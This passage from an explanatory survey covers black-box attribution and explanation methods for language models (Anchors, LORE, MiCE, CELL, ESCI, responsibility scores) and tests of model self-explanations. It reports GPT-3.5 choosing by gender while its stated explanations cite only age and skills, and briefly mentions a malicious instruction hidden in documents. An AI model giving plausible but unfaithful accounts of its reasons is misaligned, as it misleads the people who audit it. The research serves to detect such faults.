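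Monteiro Paes and colleagues partly address this by producing explanations with one scalarizer and evaluating them with another. C-LIME with BERTScore still outperformed PartitionSHAP when evaluated with log-probability, on both DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large. This is good evidence, since BERTScore doesn't use the probabilities. Their check on Llama-3 is much weaker because the scalarizers used for explanation (BART) and evaluation (SUMM) both run on the same summarization model, and their rankings on XSUM had a correlation of 0.95.

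The same caution applies to the comparison with self-explanations, in which a model states which parts of its input mattered. The researchers numbered the sentences and phrases of each article and asked the model to list the most important ones for its summary. On XSUM, with log-probability as the score, Granite-3.3-8B's own list had an area of 9.5, against 18.9 for C-LIME. With BART as the score, the areas were 12.4 and 15.4. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3 they were closer, at 10.5 against 12.7 on XSUM and 13.5 against 14.1 on CNN/Daily Mail.

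MExGen scored higher than the models in every comparison, but unlike them, it had repeatedly measured the score used for the evaluation. DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched it on CNN/Daily Mail with one extra call per article. Evaluating with a score that neither MExGen nor the models had used would make the comparison fairer.

People could serve as such a judge. In MExGen's user study, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company compared highlighted articles. Asked which explanation better showed how DistilBART had produced its summary, 57% chose the one based on BERTScore and 35% the one based on log-probability. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that having access only to the model's text may sometimes involve no loss.

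That conclusion goes too far, because participants saw the article, the summary and the highlights, but not what the model did when a phrase was missing. They could judge only whether an explanation looked right. Their faithfulness ratings did not differ significantly between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP, although the areas for the same model and dataset were 13.6 and 9.4. The researchers acknowledge that the study measures perception rather than fidelity.

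### Asking the model for the number

Instead of comparing texts, we can also ask the model how confident it is. Most research on stated confidence tests calibration, such as whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Good calibration isn't enough for attribution, because a model that always states 80% and is right four times in five is perfectly calibrated, yet every word of every prompt would score zero.

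Attribution needs a score that changes when evidence is removed, and the rounding that Dai and Wang found in recent models makes small effects hard to detect.

A stated confidence can miss the effect of a perturbation partly because it is generated text. Suppose the model would write "90" with probability 0.6 and "80" with probability 0.4. If removing a word changes these probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, greedy decoding still returns "90". The average stated confidence drops from 86 to 85.5, but detecting that drop requires many samples.

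Stated confidence can also refer to a different answer from the original one. In the earlier example about Mia, removing "to Oslo" might change the answer from "Oslo" to "Lyon", with 90% confidence in each. Subtracting one confidence from the other then gives a score of zero to the most important words in the prompt. To avoid this, the question has to name the original answer, as in "Given this text, how likely is it that Mia lives in Oslo?"

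### Training a second model to supply the score

A scalarizer still requires a call to the large model for every perturbation. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* moves these calls into training. It trains a small substitute on the large model's answers, then explains new answers without querying the large model. In 2009, Baehrens and colleagues similarly fitted a smooth classifier to another classifier's labels.

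The method, ESCI, uses two networks. An energy model gives a number E(x, y) to a prompt and a response, where low energy means that they belong together. An interpreter then learns from the energy model which prompt sentences matter. Training has four steps:

1. Collect prompts and the target model's responses, split them into sentences, and convert each sentence into an embedding.
2. Train the energy model to tell genuine pairs from false ones. Some false pairs combine a prompt with a response by a human or another language model, which teaches the target's style. Others combine part of a prompt with part of an unrelated response, which teaches which sentences go together.
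3. Train the interpreter to select prompt sentences for a chosen part of the response. It learns to choose sentences that have low energy with that part, to leave behind sentences that have high energy with it, and to choose as few as possible.
4. Optionally, send some of the shortened prompts to the target model and use its new responses to update the energy model.

In step 2, the loss for a genuine pair is

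−log [h(x, y) / (h(x, y) + sum over false pairs of h(x′, y′))], with h(x, y) = exp(−E(x, y)/τ)

This is the softmax formula again, with negative energies as logits and τ as the temperature. The task becomes picking the genuine pair from a set of candidates, so the energy model doesn't have to calculate a probability over all possible texts.

The two networks and their embedding model have about 181 million parameters. The targets were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o mini, on open questions from the HC3 dataset and biographies written from lists of facts (WikiBio). One experiment tested whether the energy model could pick the prompt sentence that supported a response over a distractor on the same topic. It was right 57.2% of the time when trained only on style, which is little better than chance. Its accuracy was 84.2% when trained only on matching parts, and 95.4% when trained on a mixture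 with 90% of the weight on matching.

These results are awkward for a method meant to explain one particular model. Style distinguishes GPT-4o mini from other models, but learning style alone hardly helped to find the right sentence. Any competent model can match a question to a relevant reply, and the energy model could learn much of this from another model's responses. A good result on this test therefore doesn't show that the explanations are specific to the target model.

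The comparisons with other explanations support the same conclusion. When ESCI explained GPT-4o mini's responses on HC3, in 75% of cases its top sentence was among those that Gemini 2.5 Flash rated highest. It was among those that GPT-4o mini itself rated highest in 64% of cases, the lowest rate of the five language models compared. This isn't decisive, because a model's explanation of its own responses may be wrong.

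Leave-one-out scores are a better reference because they come from the target model's behaviour. On WikiBio, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target, ESCI's top sentence was among those with the highest leave-one-out scores in 58% of cases. It agreed with a simple string-matching program in 71%. ESCI therefore resembled a search for shared wording more than a measurement of what Llama does when a sentence is missing.

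The paper describes its approach as observational rather than causal. It also tests the approach by querying the target model with only the selected sentences, or with only the others, and using an entailment model to check whether the new answer still conveys the target sentence. Because this test queries the model under study again, it can catch errors that a comparison with other explanations would miss.

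A substitute is most likely to mislead when the target model behaves unreasonably. Suppose the target's legal advice depends on the client's name, as in a case Rauba and colleagues describe. If most of the training pairs link legal advice to legal facts, the substitute will probably select the facts and not the name. Deleting or replacing the name in a query to the target could expose the bias.

One could measure how specific a substitute is to its target model by training a substitute for each of two targets and giving both substitutes the same prompts and responses. If their explanations are the same where the targets' leave-one-out scores differ, the substitutes have learned how prompts and responses usually fit together and don't explain either target in particular.

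## Which methods need nothing but the answer?

The fixes so far try to recover a number the model doesn't return. Another approach is to ask questions we can answer from the label alone, such as which words are enough to keep the label and which must be removed to change it.

A sufficient set is a set of words that keeps the answer the same whatever happens to the rest. In the three-word example with a threshold of 0.5, "great" and "moving" are each a sufficient set on their own, because every copy that contains either word is positive. The smallest flip is the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label, and here it contains both words. Responsibility gives each word a score of 1/(1 + k), where k is the fewest other words that must change before this word becomes decisive. "Great" becomes decisive once "moving" is removed, so k = 1 and its responsibility is 1/2.

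| | Label at 0.5 | Label at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient sets | "great"; "moving" | "great" and "moving" together |
| Smallest flips | "great" and "moving" together | "great"; "moving" |
| Responsibility of "great" | 1/2 | 1 |
| Responsibility of "moving" | 1/2 | 1 |
| Responsibility of "slow" | 0 | 0 |

Unlike Banzhaf values under uniform masks, all three measures differ between the two thresholds.

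Trying every combination to find the smallest flip soon takes many calls to the model. A 20-word text has 21,700 copies with at most five words missing. Another procedure takes only n + 1 calls for n words. It starts from the empty text, if that has a different label, and puts the words back one at a time. It leaves out any word that would bring the original label back, and the words left out at the end form a flip. The result can depend on the order. At a threshold of 0.7, restoring "great", "moving" and "slow" in that order leaves out both "great" and "moving". The reverse order leaves out only "great", which is the smallest flip.

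### Anchors

No one can test a sufficient set against everything that might happen to the other words. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, therefore replace certainty with a high probability. Let D be a distribution of perturbed texts and A a set of words from the original text x. Then

precision(A) = share of texts z from D that have the label f(x), among those containing all of A

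coverage(A) = share of texts z from D that contain all of A

A set A is an anchor if its precision is at least τ (0.95 in the paper). If several sets qualify, the best is the one with the highest coverage. For the review "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "not" and "bad", which gives the rule that if both words are present, the model almost always answers "positive".

In the three-word example with uniform masks and a threshold of 0.5, "great" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/2. "Slow" has a precision of 3/4. The pair "great" and "moving" also has a precision of 1, but its coverage is 1/4, so the method ranks either word alone above the pair.

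The search builds rules one word at a time:

1. Start with an empty rule and make one candidate for each word that could join it.
2. Estimate each candidate's precision by running the model on perturbed texts that contain its words. Stop when it is clear which candidates are best.
3. Keep the ten best candidates and extend each by another word. This is a beam search, which makes one poor early choice less harmful.
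4. If a candidate might be an anchor, keep sampling until its confidence interval for precision lies entirely above or below 0.95.
5. Return the anchor with the highest coverage. Candidates with lower coverage than the best anchor so far can be dropped, because extra words never increase coverage.

Step 2 uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm. To find a single best candidate, it repeatedly samples the one with the highest estimated precision and the rival with the highest upper confidence limit, so it makes few calls for clearly poor candidates. It stops when the rival's upper limit is no more than a small tolerance above the leader's lower limit.

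Checking a rule still takes many calls. Even if every sampled text keeps the label, it takes 59 samples to be 95% confident that the rule's precision is at least 0.95, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. Testing each word of a 20-word text with 59 samples would take 1,180 calls before the search tried any pairs of words. Ribeiro and colleagues report that their explanations took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

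A study tested anchors on 26 students with some training in machine learning. The students saw ten predictions by a model, then one or two explanations, and had to predict what the model would do in new cases or answer "I don't know". In two tasks, the model predicted income or re-arrest from tables of personal data. In the other two, it answered questions about an image. The table shows the results after one explanation.

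| Task | Correct, no explanation | Correct, LIME | Correct, anchor | Cases answered, LIME | Cases answered, anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Re-arrest | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| Image 1 | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Image 2 | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

The first three percentages count only the cases that students answered. On the income task, students with LIME were right in about 61% of all cases and wrong in 28%, while students with an anchor were right in 43% and never wrong. Anchors mainly helped students know when not to guess. Students also took less time per prediction with anchors on every task, and 21 of the 26 preferred them. The advantage was less consistent after a second explanation. Precision on the income task was 87.4% with anchors and 89.9% with LIME, although anchors were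 well ahead on re-arrest.

### What an anchor depends on

An anchor holds only for the perturbations used to find it. Suppose each word in the three-word example has a 0.9 probability of staying instead of 0.5. "Great" and "moving" then disappear together in only 1% of copies, so the empty rule, which requires no words, has a precision of 0.99 and meets the definition of an anchor.

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the anchor words fixed and replace the others with random words of the same part of speech, choosing similar words more often. In one of their experiments, a model shown an image of a dog answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?" The anchor was the word "What", and the model also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" This reveals a real weakness in the model, but only for questions of that form. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge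 that every perturbation method depends on the choice of distribution, and that a good one is still hard to find in some domains.

Anchors can also become too long to be useful. In one income prediction, the model gave the predicted class a probability of 0.57, and the anchor included nine of the person's twelve attributes. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more informative in such cases. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the search may find no suitable rule if the required precision is set too high. In principle, the full text is always an anchor, since it produces the original label.

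That last guarantee fails if the model samples its answers. When the three-word classifier samples its label at temperature 1, the precision of "great" under uniform masks falls from 1 to 0.87, so "great" is no longer an anchor. "Great" and "moving" together have a precision of 0.96. If the user required 0.97, no set of words would qualify, not even the full text, which has a precision of 0.95.

Two anchors with opposite labels can also apply to the same new text. If "superb" is an anchor for "positive" in one review and "dull" is an anchor for "negative" in another, a review with both words matches both anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely when precision is high, and suggest raising the precision threshold if it happens.

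### Rules from labelled neighbours

Random perturbations may rarely change the label, in which case they reveal little about where it changes. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, search for such changes deliberately. Their method, LORE, creates artificial cases close to the original, half of them intended to have the same label and half the other label. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best cases, recombines their features and changes some at random. To find cases with the other label, it maximises

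fitness(z) = 1[f(z) ≠ f(x)] + 1 − d(x, z) − 1[z = x]

Here d is a distance between 0 and 1, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. A case scores well if it has a different label and is close to the original. For the other half, the first bracket raises the score of cases with the same label.

LORE then fits a decision tree to the labelled cases. The path that the original case follows through the tree becomes the rule, and the paths that lead to the other label with the fewest changes to the case become counterfactual rules. For example, if the tree predicts a loan refusal for a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, the rule could be "age at most 25, job clerk, income at most 900". One counterfactual rule could require an income above 900, and another could require a different type of job.

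For the three-word example, a tree might test for "great" first, and for "moving" only if "great" is absent. The rule would then be "great, therefore positive", and the counterfactual would require both words to be absent. A tree that tested for "moving" first would be equally accurate, but its rule would be "moving, therefore positive".

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three tables of personal data with three types of classifier. The tree gave the case being explained the same label as the classifier 96% of the time. But when they made the smallest change that satisfied a counterfactual rule, the classifier gave the tree's new label in only 59% of cases. This was still the highest rate among five ways of generating the neighbours. An applicant could therefore make the change a rule suggests and get the same decision. One more call to the classifier would catch this, so a user should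 test every suggested change before reporting it.

Different runs can also produce different rules. The researchers ran LORE and Anchors ten times on the same cases and measured how much the features in the rules overlapped, where 1 means identical sets. For one type of classifier on German credit data, the overlap was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors. On data about criminal defendants, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.71 and 0.70.

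LORE assumes that the user can query the classifier as often as necessary. With the default 1,000 neighbours and ten generations, the two searches evaluate about 11,000 cases, far more than most people would want to send to a commercial language model. The method also works only on tables, and the researchers leave text to future work.

### The smallest edit that changes a label

Deleting words shows only how a model responds to their absence. Removing "great" from a review, for example, doesn't show what happens if the critic says "awful" instead. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) looks for a small, fluent edit that changes the model's label to a chosen alternative. As in Yin and Neubig's contrastive explanations, the user asks why the model gave one answer rather than another.

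MiCE first trains an editor, a version of the language model T5, to fill gaps in a text so that the result fits a given label. It then masks the words that matter most to the classifier, gives the editor the gapped text with a new label, and tests 15 ways to fill the gaps. A binary search adjusts how much of the text to mask, between 0% and 55%. If the classifier doesn't assign the new label to any version, the next round starts from the three versions for which it gave that label the highest probability.

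| Task | Edits that produced the new label | Average size of edit |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 17.3% of the words |
| Newsgroup topics | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| Reading questions | 91.5% | 33.1% |

The most revealing edits were very small. In one positive review, changing the rating from "7/10" to "4/10" made the classifier answer "negative", although the rest of the text was still full of praise. Across 902 reviews with edits of at most 5%, MiCE changed ratings far more often than their frequency would suggest. This kind of check helps an auditor because anyone can read the edited review and see that the label is wrong.

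An edit is only one of many possible explanations, so it shouldn't be presented as the only reason for a label. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits to 76 reviews with edits people had made to reverse the sentiment of the same reviews. The edits were similar in size, at 17.9% and 14.9% of the words, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. Some difference is expected, because the people were trying to change the true sentiment rather than this classifier's label.

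The edits may also not be the smallest possible. Ross and colleagues say that their search takes too much computation to guarantee that no part of an edit would be enough by itself. Each round after the first tests 180 edited texts, and the search takes about 15 seconds for an average film review.

MiCE also needs more than the answer, although its final explanation contains only texts and labels. It uses the classifier's gradients to decide what to mask and the classifier's probabilities to choose which edits to continue from. Labels alone wouldn't show which of the failed edits came closest to changing the label.

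### Contrasts for generated text

Generated answers provide more guidance than a label, because an edit that doesn't reverse an answer may still change its wording. But someone has to decide which changes count. One option is to ask a yes-or-no question about the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for a translation system by asking whether the output contained a particular Portuguese word. For the prompt about Mia, the question could be whether the answer names Oslo. This works well when the user cares about one fact, but not when they want to find any important difference in a long answer.

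Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, let the user supply a function that scores how much a new answer differs from the original. If y(x) is the model's answer to prompt x, the task is to

minimise the change from x to x′, subject to g(x, y(x), y(x′)) ≥ δ

where g is the score and δ the smallest difference that counts. One of their scores measures whether the new answer contradicts the original, using a model trained on natural language inference. Another measures whether the new answer is less helpful. A third, for summaries, rewards different wording, so a paraphrase can pass as a real change.

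The simpler algorithm, m-CELL, splits the prompt into chunks of one or more words. It replaces each chunk in turn with text from T5, runs the language model on every new prompt, and keeps the replacement with the highest score. If that score is below δ, it repeats this on the remaining chunks. For n chunks, this can take n(n + 1)/2 calls to the language model, or 210 for 20 chunks and 20,100 for 200.

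The main algorithm, CELL, works within a fixed budget of calls. It starts with several changed prompts, some made from the original and others from earlier attempts, and tests further changes to each. It then keeps the most promising and tests more changes to those, gradually spending the budget on fewer starting points. If the search reaches a dead end, a new round can begin from a different starting point.

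In one example, Llama 3.1 8B described political trends as complex when asked about "right-wing conservatism", but gave an opposing answer when the prompt said only "conservatism". Luss and colleagues tested both algorithms on 500 prompts about moral questions. The table gives the results for chunks of two words.

| Model | Required change | Contrast found, m-CELL | Contrast found, CELL | Average edit, CELL |
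|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | less helpful answer | 90% | 95% | 21% of the prompt |
| Llama 3.1 8B | contradiction | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | less helpful answer | 89% | 95% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | contradiction | 66% | 79% | 25% |

CELL found more contrasts, but its edits were slightly larger. On news articles, its number of calls levelled off as the documents grew longer, while m-CELL became so slow that the researchers stopped each explanation after two minutes.

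CELL produced a contradiction in 75% to 85% of cases, depending on the temperature, while simply asking Llama 3.1 8B to edit the prompt so that the answer would change did so in only 12% to 15%. The setup strongly favours CELL, which could test many edits and keep the best, while the baseline had one attempt. CELL also searched for edits that made the answers contradict each other, which is what an inference model then measured in the evaluation. A fairer baseline would request as many edits as CELL tests and use the same score to choose among them.

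Searching for a contradiction can also mislead when answers vary by chance. Suppose two answers to the same prompt contradict each other 2% of the time. A search that makes 100 calls then has an 87% chance of seeing at least one contradiction, even if none of its edits affects the answer. The contradiction score doesn't correct for this, because it compares the new answer only with the original answer, not with other answers to the original prompt. CELL's success rate rose from 75% to 84% as the temperature rose from 0.25 to 1.75, and chance may explain part of that increase.

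A user can guard against this by setting δ above the usual difference between repeated answers to the unchanged prompt, and by rerunning both prompts several times after the search finds a contrast, since a contrast that appears in only one of ten repetitions doesn't explain much.

### Responsibility

Sufficient sets and edits explain an answer with groups of words, but a user may still want a score for each word. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines such a score for causes in general. Its first example is an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, so a test that changes one vote at a time finds no cause. Leave-one-out fails in the same way when removing any single word leaves the answer unchanged, because every word then scores 0.

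Their solution is to count how many other votes (k) would have to change before one vote became decisive. After five voters switch sides, the result is 6 to 5, so k = 5 and each of the 11 voters has a responsibility of 1/6. If the original vote had been 6 to 5, each of the winner's voters would have had a responsibility of 1. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), the measure agrees, at least qualitatively, with how people assign responsibility.

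Another of their examples has the same structure as the review with a threshold of 0.5. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock would shatter it. If we know only who threw and whether the bottle broke, each has a responsibility of 1/2. If we also know that Suzy's rock arrived first, her responsibility is still 1/2 but Billy's is 0, because his rock never hit the bottle. Someone who sees only a model's answers has the first kind of knowledge. The network may have used "great" and not "moving", but deleting words can't reveal that if "moving" would have produced the same answer without "great".

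Bertossi and colleagues adapted responsibility to classifiers that return only 0 or 1. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to Alice, who is 30. Reducing her number of recent credit inquiries wouldn't get her the loan by itself, but it would if she were also 35. Because one other feature, her age, also has to change, the inquiries have a responsibility of 1/2.

They also consider how typical a change is. If the bank would have accepted Alice had she been born in Luxembourg, her birthplace is technically decisive, but few applicants come from there and nearly every other birthplace leads to the same refusal. Their score, RESP, therefore averages over the possible values of the feature:

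RESP(i) = [f(e) − average of f(e) over the values of feature i] / (1 + k)

Here e is the applicant after k other changes that leave the label unchanged, and k is the smallest number of such changes that gives a nonzero score. In a text, we could delete "moving" and then use a language model to generate replacements for "great". If 40% of the replacements made the label negative, "great" would score 0.4/2 = 0.2. If we deleted "great" instead of replacing it, it would score 1/2.

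The average must be taken over a population, and Bertossi and colleagues found problems with both simple choices they studied. They conclude that RESP is meaningless if the population is only the customers in the data, probably because few of them differ from Alice in just one feature. Drawing every feature independently solves that problem but ignores correlations, so it can produce unrealistic applicants. On a credit-risk task, RESP came close to an explanation that uses the model's internals.

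In 2021 Chockler, Kroening and Sun applied responsibility to image classifiers, where the parts are regions of the picture instead of words. If either of two visible wheels is enough for the label "bicycle", for example, each wheel has a responsibility of 1/2.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that the score depends only on the size of the smallest group a part belongs to, not on how many such groups there are. Suppose a review contains "superb", "great" and "moving", and would be positive with either "superb" alone or both of the other words. Removing "superb" and either of the others changes the label, so all three words have a responsibility of 1/2. Yet "superb" is enough by itself and belongs to both of the smallest groups. The paper proposes a score based on the Shapley value, which counts every group. Here the Shapley values are 2/3 for "superb"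 and 1/6 for each of the others.

The objection is correct if the aim is to rank the words, but counting every group requires testing or sampling many more copies. For a 20-word text, testing the 211 copies with at most two words missing finds every word with a responsibility of 1/2 or more. It also shows how many of the pairs that change the label contain each word, which is two for "superb".

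## How can an explanation, including the model's own, be checked from answers alone?

Two explanation methods often attribute the same answer to different words. The usual check is to delete the words each method ranks highest and compare the effects. When only the answer is visible, most deletions don't change it, so this check often can't distinguish a good explanation from a poor one.

### Ties and flat stretches

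In the three-word example with a threshold of 0.5, deleting any one word leaves the label unchanged, so the flip rate is 0 for every ranking of the words. The same is true of the 73.6% of film reviews for which Zhou and Shah found that deleting the top-ranked word did not change RoBERTa's label. The flip rate can distinguish better explanations from worse ones only on the remaining 26.4%.

The flip fraction removes more words, but its result depends on how the check handles ties. Leave-one-out from labels gives all three words a score of 0, so the check has to remove them in random order. Two of the six orders remove "great" and "moving" first, which changes the label after two words and gives the best possible result, 2/3. The other four orders take all three words. The average is 0.89, but an explanation with no information still gets the best possible result one time in three.

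ChatGPT's own word scores contain many ties as well. In sentences of about 18 words, Huang and colleagues counted an average of 2.72 distinct values per sentence when ChatGPT gave the scores before the class, and 5.69 when it gave the class first. Much of the order in which they removed words was therefore random. The stated confidence also stayed the same over several removals in a row, which gives no evidence about which of those words mattered more.

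Under these conditions, confirming a small difference between methods requires a very large test. Suppose one explanation changes the label in 18% of sentences and another in 16%, and exactly one of them does so in 10% of sentences. An 80% chance of detecting the difference then requires about 2,000 sentences, while Huang and colleagues had 100.

Their methods scored alike but disagreed about which words mattered. The researchers suggest that the checks may be too weak to separate good explanations from bad ones, or that all the explanations were mediocre and a much better one exists. Testing a random ranking would help to decide between these possibilities. If it scored as well as the others, either the check is too weak or none of the explanations is any good. A planted cue can tell these two cases apart.

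### A check that leave-one-out cannot lose

Some checks favour one method by definition. Zhou and Shah say that an explanation e* solves a measure m for a text x if

m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e) for every other explanation e

They prove that leave-one-out solves two of the common measures. It solves the rank correlation because that measure compares leave-one-out with itself, and the flip rate because no removal is more likely to change the label than the one that lowers the probability most.

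For the flip rate, the proof only works with two classes. With three, removing one word might lower the top class's probability from 0.60 to 0.45 and leave the others at 0.275 each, so the label stays the same. Removing another word might lower the top class only to 0.48 but raise a rival to 0.50. Leave-one-out ranks the first word higher, although only removing the second changes the label. This problem disappears if leave-one-out uses labels instead of probabilities, because any word whose removal changes the label then scores 1.

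Leave-one-out had the highest flip rate on ChatGPT, but that isn't evidence that it explains ChatGPT better than LIME does. Similarly, a ranking that starts with the smallest set of words whose removal flips the answer always has the best possible flip fraction.

Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who trusts a measure should search for the explanation that maximises it. They used a beam search to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. On film reviews, the search reached 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME and 0.006 for random scores. It also achieved a lower (better) flip fraction than LIME, 25.2% compared with 28.1%, although it did not optimise for that measure.

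Zhou and Shah found little sign that the search was exploiting quirks of the model. This is more reassuring than the experiments by Hase and colleagues, in which a search could do well by choosing odd fragments, but both studies used ordinary classifiers with readable probabilities. Zhou and Shah also found that random scores did best on one measure, which adds words back from least to most important and checks whether the probability rises steadily. Random scores reached 0.599 and LIME 0.342, which is a good reason to include a random baseline in every comparison.

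### Planting a cue

One way to avoid this circularity is to give the model a reason that the tester knows and the explanation method doesn't. Zhou and Shah replaced the labels of their film reviews with random ones, so that the original words no longer predicted the label. They then added a cue that matched the new label and trained a model on the altered reviews. The model had to use the cue to label these reviews accurately.

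They planted three types of cue. One was a single word, such as "awful" or "brilliant", at the start or end of the review. Another was a whole sentence, such as "Not worth the money!" The third changed common words throughout the text, such as turning every article into "a" for one label and "the" for the other. For a text with k cue words, precision is the fraction of the explanation's k highest-ranked words that are cue words.

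| Cue | Labels that get a cue | Leave-one-out | LIME | SHAP | Beam search | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| One sentence | both | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| One sentence | positive only | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Common words | both | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Common words | positive only | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.28 |

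Every method finds a single planted word, so a test with one planted word mainly identifies methods that don't work at all. Leave-one-out does worst on the common words, probably because the cues are redundant. The procedure changed an average of 27% of the words in a text, and when a text contains five cues, removing any one of them hardly affects the model's answer.

The scores for whole sentences are harder to interpret because a model can recognise "A total waste of time" by the word "waste" alone. An explanation that gives "of" a low score may then be right, but its precision still falls.

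When only positive texts have a cue, the model can classify a text as negative because it lacks the cue. Scores for the words in the text cannot show this, so Zhou and Shah left those negative texts out of the calculation.

The test requires retraining, which a user of a commercial model usually can't do. They can instead plant a cue in the prompt, such as an instruction to answer "negative" whenever a review mentions Tuesday. Before testing an explanation method, they should add "Tuesday" to several reviews and confirm that the answer changes. The malicious instruction that Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid in their documents was such a cue. But a strong cue is easier to find than the many weak reasons behind an ordinary answer, so finding it is a minimum requirement for an explanation method.

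### Asking the model

A self-explanation takes almost no extra computation, and on ChatGPT it did about as well as LIME. It can also include a broad reason, such as a candidate's experience, that scores for single words would not show.

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) give two reasons why a self-explanation might be accurate. First, the same network produces the answer and the explanation, so in principle it could simulate its own behaviour. Second, even without that ability, a model that imitates people well in both its answers and its explanations would give explanations that match its answers.

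The argument from imitation can also count against self-explanations. A model that has learned how people justify decisions may give a plausible reason for an answer that depended on something else. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, and notes that self-explanations convince people although it is unclear whether they describe the model's behaviour.

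A model's explanation can omit a factor that affects its answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now described as a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

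The swap required only the model's answers, and it revealed a reason that someone reading the explanations would have missed. In most tests of self-explanations, researchers likewise change the input, check whether the answer changes, and compare the result with what the model wrote.

### Tests that count flips

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, insert words instead of removing them. Let W be the inserted words, m(x) the model's label for a text x, and e(x) its explanation of that label. The counterfactual test calls an explanation unfaithful if

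m(x with W) ≠ m(x), and no word of W appears in e(x with W)

In one example, a model had to judge how the sentence "A tall person in a suit" relates to a description of a musician in a black suit. It answered "neutral". Adding "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to "contradiction", but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention "blue".

They fine-tuned T5 models to answer and explain, and trained a second model to propose insertions. They also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. For each dataset, the table gives the highest rate among four training setups.

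| Dataset | Some insertion changed the label | Changed, and missing from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (relations between two sentences) | 67% | 37% |
| CoS-E (multiple-choice common sense) | 67% | 59% |
| ComVE (which sentence defies common sense) | 63% | 52% |

These rates depend on how many insertions one tries, since more attempts find more that change the label. An inserted word may also change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the text. Atanasova and colleagues mention both problems and warn against treating the rates as an overall measure of unfaithfulness.

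Their other test, for sufficiency, builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same label. For ComVE, they replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation itself, and up to 40% of explanations failed. For e-SNLI, they could build new inputs for fewer than half of the texts, because the explanation had to match a template.

Madsen and colleagues test explanations that the model writes in a checkable form. They ask for one of three things: a list of the words needed for the answer, a copy of the text with those words redacted, or a small edit that would reverse the answer. A separate conversation then gives the model the changed text. The explanation passes if

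m(x without the named words) = "unknown", or m(edited x) = the requested label

The new conversation matters because a chatbot that still has the request for a reversed answer in its context may just give that answer. The model can also answer "unknown" when the text is too incomplete to classify, whereas Huang and colleagues had told ChatGPT to classify incomplete text anyway. Madsen and colleagues take "unknown" to mean that the essential words are gone.

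They tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on four tasks, using only texts that the model had classified correctly. No type of explanation was reliable throughout. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 wrote edits that reversed its answer on film reviews but not on the other tasks, while its word lists passed on only two tasks, neither of which was film reviews. For film reviews, Mistral was best at listing words and the larger Falcon at redacting them. Rewording the prompts made little difference to Llama 2.

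Passing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. A model that answers "unknown" whenever it sees many redactions would pass with any long list of words, so a tester should also redact the same number of random words for comparison. Madsen and colleagues point out that redacting the entire text would pass too, though they didn't see this happen. When a rewritten review reverses the answer, the tester may not know which change caused the reversal.

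The check can also be too strict. In the three-word example with a threshold of 0.5, a model that names only "great" fails because "moving" keeps the label positive, even though "great" was one of the reasons for the label. The check requires a complete list, but most people who ask for the important words would accept a partial one.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that many of these tests measure only whether a model's outputs agree with each other. The objection is correct if a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation. But someone who wants to know what would change the answer needs the explanation to agree with the model's later answers.

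### Replacing the flip with a shift in probability

An explanation can pass the counterfactual test by repeating the whole input, since it then never omits the inserted word and its unfaithfulness is 0%. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, argue that a useful explanation must also leave out what didn't matter. They add that counting flips is a poor measure of an effect's size, because a shift in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts while a shift from 1% to 49% doesn't.

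They measure the effect of an insertion by the total variation distance (TVD) between the model's probabilities before and after it:

TVD = ½ × sum over all classes k of |p(k) before − p(k) after|

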